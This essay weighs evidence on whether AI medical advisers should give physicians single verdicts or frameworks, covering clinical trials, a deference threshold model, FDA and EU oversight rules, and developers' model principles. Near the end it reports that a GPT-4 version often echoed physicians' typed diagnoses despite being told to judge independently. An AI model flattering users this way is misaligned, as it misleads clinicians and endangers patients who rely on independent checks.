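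Goh's team then studied decisions about treatment and further tests in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). 92 physicians worked on five cases that unfolded in stages, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher. They also took about two minutes longer per case, but the extra time explained little of the gain. Physicians lost no marks for wrong answers, so the scores could have hidden new errors. But in a separate rating, the share of answers that could have caused severe harm was almost the same with GPT-4 (7.7%) as without it (7.5%).

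*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* compares these results with those of a third trial, by McDuff and colleagues, in which 20 physicians listed up to ten possible diagnoses for difficult published cases.

| Trial | Measure | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Score for diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Score for management decisions | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
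| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Right diagnosis on the list | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In the second trial, physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield suspects that the physicians were deferring to the model (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, 2026). They may have been, but similar averages don't establish this, because the two groups could have got different things right.

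Physicians using GPT-4 had scored about as well as GPT-4 alone, but a newer model soon scored far higher than they had. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave the same five management cases to o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Its median score was 89%, compared with 41% for the physicians who had used GPT-4.

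Written cases make an AI look more capable than it is, because a physician has already decided which facts to include. Brodeur and colleagues therefore also used the unedited records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three points, using only the text available at the time. Two other physicians scored the lists and could rarely tell which ones came from the AI.

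| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First examination by a doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The figures show how often the list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it. At triage, o1's 67% is well below the 80% threshold in the first example, but that threshold was for an expert who was right 80% of the time with a framework. These physicians were right about half the time without help. If a framework raised that to 60%, and *a* and *b* stayed at 0.95 and 0.20, the threshold would be 53%. So a machine's verdict may still be worth hearing on problems that experts find harder, even if the machine makes many mistakes.

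The study compared o1 with only two physicians, neither of whom could see or question the patients. Xing adds that it includes no analysis of the patients for whom o1 failed. If o1's errors were concentrated among elderly people or those with unusual symptoms, every hospital using it would fail the same kinds of patients. On a separate set of teaching cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which matter most when some errors do more harm than others.

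Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, does not think o1's results justify replacing doctors. He told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the most obvious use is detecting when a doctor may be going in the wrong direction. That would be a form of critiquing, in which the machine comments only when there is a reason to.

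### Would the machine do better alone?

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors go much further in an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that AI alone will probably soon outperform both physicians and physicians using AI at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. If so, having a physician correct the AI would make care worse.

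Their main general evidence is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The combinations did worse by 0.23 standard deviations on average (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They tended to outperform people alone when people were better than the AI, but to fall short of the AI alone when the AI was better.

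This is a demanding comparison, because a team can do worse than its better member and still beat the other one, as the physicians in McDuff's study did when they used AI. The result is therefore evidence against asking people to supervise a superior machine, but it doesn't show that people decide worse when they see the machine's advice. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that also found that teams of clinicians and AI did no better than AI alone.

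The threshold model shows how this can happen. An expert who reviews verdicts improves on the machine only if she corrects more wrong verdicts than she spoils right ones, which requires (1 − *p*)*b* > *p*(1 − *a*), or

*p* < *b* / (*b* + 1 − *a*).

For the expert with *b* = 0.45, the limit is 90%. When the machine is right between 70% and 90% of the time, she does better with its verdicts than with a framework, and better than the machine would do alone. For the expert with *b* = 0.20, the limit is 80%, the same as her threshold for preferring verdicts, so she has no such range.

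Suppose the machine is right 99% of the time. The stronger expert makes 5.5 errors in every 100 cases, to the machine's one, and nine tenths of her errors come from rejecting correct verdicts. Emanuel makes the same point in an interview, *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), where he imagines doctors correcting an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. To make fewer errors than the 99% machine, the expert would have to accept more than 99.5% of its correct verdicts. She might manage that if she overruled it only when she had strong evidence it lacked, such as a weak pulse nobody had recorded.

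Even so, she would make far fewer errors with the verdicts than with a framework, which leaves her wrong in 20 cases out of 100. Emanuel's argument is about who should make the final decision, but if he is right about the machines' accuracy, it is also a reason not to hide their conclusions from physicians who still make that decision.

Critics mostly dispute whether success on tests will carry over to patients. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), nearly all the essay's data come from written cases and simulations. Southwick reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol called the claim unproven because the studies were not based on real-world medicine, and that Emanuel agrees AI needs more testing in real clinics. The epocrates article adds that two of the essay's four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care.

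Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, accepts that AI will often beat doctors once somebody has assembled the facts. But patients often don't know which facts matter, and in an Oxford study, AI was much worse at diagnosis when lay people described the case to it. Emanuel and co-author Abe Baker-Butler reply in the same post that those lay people were describing somebody else's symptoms. One turned "the worst headache of their life" into a "bad headache", a mistake a real patient would be less likely to make.

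They also cite a study by Zeltzer of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned each patient by chat and recommended a treatment. Physicians then saw the patient and could read the recommendation, but their recommendations were worse on average than the AI's. Real visits are better evidence than written cases, but the physicians may not have read the AI's advice. In Qazi's trial, about 30% of physicians never consulted ChatGPT. If Zeltzer's physicians often ignored the AI, the study supports making the AI's verdict more prominent at least as strongly as removing the physician.

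A second criticism is that decisions that look good on paper may not make patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* describes a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed. The essay's supporters can point to a 2023 trial with real patients, also described by Medical Economics, in which people with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Some of that gain may have come from more frequent contact, which few doctors could offer, rather than from better judgement.

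### A machine's assessment in routine screening

Breast screening in Sweden offers the best evidence that explicit machine assessments can help in ordinary practice. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the randomised trial of about 106,000 women whose detection rates Sánchez described. In the AI group, the system assigned each mammogram to one reader or the usual two, and helped radiologists detect suspicious areas.

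Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both kinds of screening cleared 98.5% of women who did not have cancer. Radiologists also had fewer mammograms to read with AI, so the benefit did not depend on extra work.

The percentages exclude any cancer not found within about two years. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, but that difference could be due to chance. Most of the improvement therefore comes from extra cancers found at screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might have grown too slowly to cause harm.

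The trial also compared standard practice with a package that included the AI's marks and sending the riskier mammograms to two readers, so the effects of the two can't be separated. No group received a framework.

### Where the machine's judgement is weaker

Screening has a fairly clear right answer, which a biopsy or the next two years will usually reveal, but many expert decisions don't have one. For example, a scientist who reviews research proposals has to judge which are worth years of work, and may never learn what the rejected ones would have produced.

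In *TASTE* (2026), Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton tested AI models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model chose the same proposal as experts 60% of the time, while the researchers estimated that a human would do so 77% of the time. Coin tosses would match the model's score about 4% of the time, and picking the best of several models makes a lucky score more likely. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near chance and a third below it, so general progress in AI had not carried over to this task.

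Suppose a reviewer is right 77% of the time with a framework, and 95% of the time when given a correct verdict (*a* = 0.95). If the reviewer is right 20% of the time when given a wrong verdict (*b* = 0.20), the machine must be right more than 76% of the time for its verdicts to help. If *b* = 0.45, it must be right more than 64% of the time. The best model is right 60% of the time, which is too low in either case. It could still help by finding earlier work or pointing out a missing control group, since a reviewer can check these suggestions without trusting the model's overall judgement.

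*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness in writing proposals. Across more than 90,000 proposals, AI agents fell well short of human research communities. They were better at finding the directions a field was working on than at turning those directions into concrete approaches. Both tests use human judgement or practice as the standard, though, so a model with unusual but better ideas would also score badly.

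Medicine has decisions of this kind too. One example in the 2025 management trial is a 2-centimetre lump, quite likely to be cancer, that doctors find by chance in the upper part of a hospital patient's lung. An immediate biopsy may be best for someone unlikely to return, a scan for someone who wants to avoid an invasive procedure, and repeated imaging for someone with a short life expectancy. A machine could estimate the chance of cancer very accurately and still recommend the wrong plan because it lacks this information about the patient. Its accuracy at diagnosis is therefore a poor guide to whether it should give a verdict on treatment.

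Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman make a similar argument in a commentary described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They think AI will take on more of diagnosis, but that choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept. They also think someone must be accountable for departing from the textbook. These are good reasons for a physician to make the decision, but weaker reasons to withhold the AI's recommendation from her, as long as she can see which values and circumstances it assumed.

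### When there is little time

A framework takes time to use, and some patients can't wait. Suppose that in a fraction *h* of all cases, the delay harms a patient whom the physician would otherwise have treated successfully. Her effective accuracy with a framework is then *c* − *h*. With the first expert's numbers, harm to five patients in 100 lowers the threshold for verdicts from 80% to 73%, and harm to 15 lowers it to 60%.

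But haste also makes a wrong verdict harder to catch. If the physician is so rushed that *b* falls from 0.20 to 0.05, a loss of five patients in 100 lowers the threshold only to 78%. The pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment likewise had to prevent a stall and had little chance to check the display. Urgency therefore favours a verdict mainly when the machine is reliable for that particular emergency.

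The emergency-room comparison gives some support for offering verdicts at triage, where o1 outperformed the physicians by the widest margin. The researchers describe triage as the point with the least information and the most urgency. Their test shows the effect of having little information, but it did not require anyone to decide faster. AI also doesn't always save time, and physicians in the management trial took longer with GPT-4, partly because they had to converse with it. For the man with a torn aorta, one line advising a scan before any antiplatelet drugs would take seconds to read, and the physician could examine the reasons while someone prepared the scanner.

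### Who bears the cost

When an AI adviser withholds its answer, the physician gets practice, understanding and the sense of having reached her own conclusion, but the patient suffers if that conclusion is wrong. To stress this harm, Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite an estimate that doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. They compare keeping physicians in charge to letting people keep driving when self-driving cars would kill fewer people.

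Withholding verdicts to preserve experts' skill puts today's patients at risk for the sake of later ones. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the first expert in the model would misjudge 7.5 more patients in every 100 with frameworks than with verdicts. Those patients might reasonably object, especially if nobody had told them that a better answer was available. Patients treated by trainees already face a similar risk, but a senior doctor is supposed to step in before a trainee's mistake does harm. A physician who records her own diagnosis and then sees the machine's before she acts gets much of the same practice with a similar safeguard.

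Passengers differ slightly from patients because their pilot is on the same aircraft and has every reason to want the best answer. Parsons and Rodman think a stake in the outcome also improves doctors' decisions, because a clinician who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. But the doctor's stake is smaller than the patient's, and it may shrink. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs' AI angst*, report that the American Medical Association wants laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product used as intended injures a patient.

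In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the association's chief executive, John Whyte, appeals to patients' wishes by asking whether people would really want to be "treated by an LLM if you have chest pain". Many would not, but a patient who wants a human physician may also want that physician to know the AI's conclusion. The man with the ripping pain has especially strong reason to want his physician to see the words "Aortic dissection" before she prescribes.

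## What do regulators and AI developers ask of an adviser?

Regulators' requirements for the software partly determine whether the physician sees "Aortic dissection" on her screen. US regulators have treated a single diagnosis differently from a list of possibilities since 2022, and European law requires that people be able to overrule some AI systems. Developers of general chatbots have also published principles that affect how their models answer experts.

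### The US exemption for decision support

In the United States, software intended to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can then require its maker to show that it is safe and effective. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision support from these rules. The statute, which GovInfo publishes, sets four conditions:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from an electrocardiogram.
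2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or gives her recommendations.
4. It enables her to "independently review the basis" for those recommendations, so that its maker does not intend her to rely primarily on them.

The FDA, not Congress, distinguished between one recommendation and several when it interpreted the condition about recommendations. In its guidance, FDA (2022) held that software giving a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" replaces the professional's judgement instead of supporting it. Software that gave a list of options qualified for the exemption, even if it ranked them, but software that gave a risk score for a particular disease or was meant for urgent decisions did not.

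The agency's reason was automation bias. It argued that people given a single answer are more likely to accept it without considering other information than people given a list. Its only citation was a 2004 conference paper on decision support in time-critical systems. Later evidence gives the rule little support, since the radiologists in Spitzer's trial adopted wrong answers more often from a ranked list than from a single diagnosis.

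Lawyers objected on other grounds. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* argues that the statute exempts software that simply provides recommendations, so the FDA had no basis for excluding software that gives only one. This is a strong argument about the statute's wording, because people usually recommend one thing. But Congress also wanted professionals to use their own judgement, and the FDA was trying to work out which software would let them do so.

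### What changed in 2026

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. The agency made a small correction later that month.

Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a specific diagnosis or directive still fails the condition about recommendations, but the agency will not enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes this as a softer stance within the same overall approach. This enforcement policy offers weaker protection than the exemption because the agency could change it without any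 change in the law.

The FDA's examples include software that produces a differential diagnosis. It may show several possibilities, or just one if the alternatives are "highly improbable". Another example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Doctors can often choose among several reasonable antibiotics, so the FDA may intend "only one option" to be read broadly. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency does not define "clinically appropriate".

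The policy also depends on the software correctly identifying when only one answer is reasonable. If an assistant never receives the nurse's note about the ripping pain, it may rate aortic dissection as highly improbable and display only "Acute coronary syndrome". It would then hide the alternatives when it was confidently wrong and the physician most needed to see them.

The FDA also dropped its argument that single answers make automation bias more likely. It now discusses automation bias under the requirement for independent review and cites the same 2004 paper for the claim that urgency makes the bias worse.

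### Reviewing the basis

Software must do more than list options to meet the requirement for independent review. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients, the information it needs, how its developers built and tested it, and how well it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts and any missing data. The 2026 version of the guidance adds that developers should avoid overloading professionals with information and put what matters most to the decision first.

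In two of the agency's examples, software fails this test. One program ranks treatments for depression by their results in clinical studies, but does not provide the full reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. The other lists follow-up options after a mammogram without showing which facts about the patient most influenced them. Both programs offer options instead of a single answer, but they are still devices because a doctor cannot check where the options came from.

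This requirement covers much of what a physician needs to resist a wrong verdict. If the assistant disclosed that it had no record of the patient's pulses, she would know that her own examination added information. But the statutory test is what the maker *intends* her to do, and the FDA says only that developers "may need" usability testing in some cases. A product could meet the requirement with thorough documentation that few doctors open. In Warren's fact-checking experiment, people shown an explanation were less likely to read all the evidence behind it.

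The developer of a large language model can report how the model performed in a trial, but would find it much harder to describe everything it learned from, or to show that its stated reasons produced its answer.

### The chest-pain assistant under both versions

Suppose the assistant uses the written reports of the man's electrocardiogram and chest X-ray. If it analysed the trace or the image itself, it would be a device under either version. The FDA would count his single troponin result as medical information, but it treats a series of readings over 24 hours as a pattern, and software that analyses patterns is also a device.

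The revision changes the reasoning in this man's case but not the outcome. In both versions, the FDA's examples of devices include software that uses electrocardiogram reports and cardiac enzyme results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack, and software that issues alerts for life-threatening conditions. Even an unranked list of diagnoses would probably make the assistant a device, because the physician has to decide quickly. In 2022, the FDA held that software for urgent decisions does more than support a professional. It now argues mainly that the physician would not have time to review the basis for the software's recommendations.

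An assistant that only displays the nurse's note might not be regulated, since the statute separately exempts software that shows records without interpreting them. But an assistant that picks out this note has arguably interpreted the record.

The revision matters more for a patient who sees a doctor at a routine appointment after months of on-and-off chest discomfort. The table is for an assistant that meets the other conditions.

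| Patient and output | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency: list of diagnoses or single diagnosis | Device | Device |
| Routine: ranked list of diagnoses | Exempt | Exempt |
| Routine: single diagnosis | Device | No enforcement if it is the only clinically appropriate option |
| Routine: long-term risk of a heart attack | Device | No enforcement if the inputs are well established |

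The rules also exempt some kinds of critiquing. Under both versions, software can warn a doctor against prescribing a non-selective beta blocker to a patient with asthma without being classified as a device. The warning is quite specific, but it responds to a decision the doctor has already proposed and is based on a known danger that she can look up.

None of this bans verdicts. A company can sell an assistant that displays "Aortic dissection" in an emergency if it meets the requirements for devices. That seems sensible, because a physician's judgement gives patients some protection when she has time to check the advice. Without that time, patients depend more on the assistant's accuracy, so regulators have a stronger reason to examine the assistant before hospitals use it.

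The FDA may eventually rely less on the form of the output. In August 2026, it requested feedback on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the FDA would assess risk under this proposal by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business federation, supports the idea but wants the FDA to refine it. On these two measures, a ranked list that doctors habitually follow could need as much scrutiny as a single answer. The discussion paper does not change the current guidance.

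### Europe's right to overrule the machine

The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in areas such as employment and critical infrastructure, as well as some AI in regulated products. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to:

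- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse the output";
- stop the system safely.

The Act gives no preference to lists over single answers. It mentions automation bias particularly for systems that provide "information or recommendations", which implies that a framework can also mislead. An assistant could give a bare verdict and still comply, provided the physician had what she needed to interpret it and was free to reject it.

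However, being free to reject advice does not give her a reason to reject it. The students in Skitka's flight simulator were free to ignore the aid, and a lesson about automation bias only partly protected them from it. Article 14 will do more for patients if hospitals test their staff with planted errors as well as telling them that mistakes are possible.

The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for policing and border control. Separate verification is important because simply adding a second person did not reduce errors in Skitka's experiment.

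These duties do not apply yet. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The 2028 date would probably apply to a diagnostic assistant that counts as a medical device.

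### Assisting a crew or deciding with it

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency classifies AI by how it shares work and authority with people. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is non-binding guidance, describes three levels.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps a person gather and analyse information | A display of nearby airports and their weather |
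| 1B | Helps a person choose what to do | A ranked list of airports for a diversion |
| 2A | Cooperates by carrying out tasks the person has assigned | Flying a diversion route that the pilot has approved |
| 2B | Collaborates towards a shared goal and can make some decisions under supervision | A virtual co-pilot that replans the flight with the captain |
| 3 | Decides and acts with little or no human supervision | An aircraft that diverts by itself |

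This resembles Parasuraman's four functions. A framework corresponds roughly to 1A and a verdict to 1B, but both count as assistance because the pilot still decides. The main boundary comes later, where the AI begins to act or share decisions with the crew.

That makes sense for deciding who has authority over the aircraft, but it is less helpful for predicting how advice affects a pilot's thinking. For example, the pilots who overlooked the traffic at Hanover did so even though they had full authority to land elsewhere.

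### The principles behind general chatbots

A physician can also type the case into a general chatbot, whose answer depends partly on principles the developer has written for the model. Anthropic published a new version of its constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, in December 2025. The table compares those two versions.

| Subject | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
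|---|---|---|
| Independent thinking | Help people reason well "by their own lights" | Help people make their own decisions, and do not steer them towards an agenda of the model's own |
| Dependence | Accept reliance that the person would endorse on reflection | Avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance |
| Candour | Never deceive, and usually volunteer useful information | Do not mislead, including by withholding important information |
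| Directness | Give frank advice and avoid needless hedging | Answer clearly, and express uncertainty where it matters |
| Professional users | Allow more latitude when there is good evidence of the person's role | On medical matters, give useful information, state its limits and suggest a professional where appropriate |

Anthropic accepts that people may rely on a source they cannot check, as they do with a good doctor or an encyclopedia, if the source is reliable and their trust depends on that reliability. This is close to Lange's view of when to defer to AI.

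OpenAI's advice to consult a professional is of little use to a physician, who already is one. Its principle that the model should equip people with information for their own decisions is more relevant to her. On its own, that principle could support giving her a framework.

### Where the principles conflict

If the physician asks what is wrong with the man, the model could help her think for herself by replying with evidence and questions, or it could be candid and direct and tell her that he may have an aortic dissection. Both documents largely support telling her, because neither treats independent thinking as a reason to hide a conclusion from someone who has asked for it. The model can give her the evidence as well.

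It is harder to say what the model should volunteer. Suppose she asks only for the dose of an antiplatelet drug, and the record she pasted in includes the weak left pulse. Both companies want their models to mention important information that a user would want, so the model should do more than give the dose. It could point out the pulse and leave her to interpret it, or say that it suspects a dissection and advise a scan before she gives the drug. The first option gives her a framework and the second a verdict, and general principles about candour do not determine which is better.

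A hospital might also want trainees to record their own diagnosis before they see the model's. Both companies let businesses that deploy their models restrict what the models do. Anthropic also wants Claude to always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere. Under that rule, the hospital could have Claude delay its answer if the trainee knows about the delay, but could not have it pretend to have no answer. Anthropic also wants Claude to provide basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, whatever the business has instructed. A warning about a possible torn aorta seems to fit the purpose of that rule, although Anthropic probably had members of the public in mind more than doctors.

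Dependence is the least settled of these matters. A physician may be glad of a quick answer at three in the morning but regret two years of quick answers if she can no longer diagnose an aortic dissection unaided. Anthropic's test is whether she would endorse her reliance after reflecting on it. This covers both cases, but a model with access to only one conversation at a time has no record of how often she has deferred before. Her hospital is better placed to find out. OpenAI's passages on dependence are mainly about emotional reliance, so they offer little guidance on professional skill.

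These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which is not evidence that the models do so. Both companies tell their models not to flatter users, for example, yet in Everett's trial, a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently often repeated the diagnoses that physicians had typed in. Newer models may do better. A hospital could check by giving a model the same cases twice, once without a physician's opinion and once with a plausible wrong diagnosis, and counting how often its answer changes to the wrong one.
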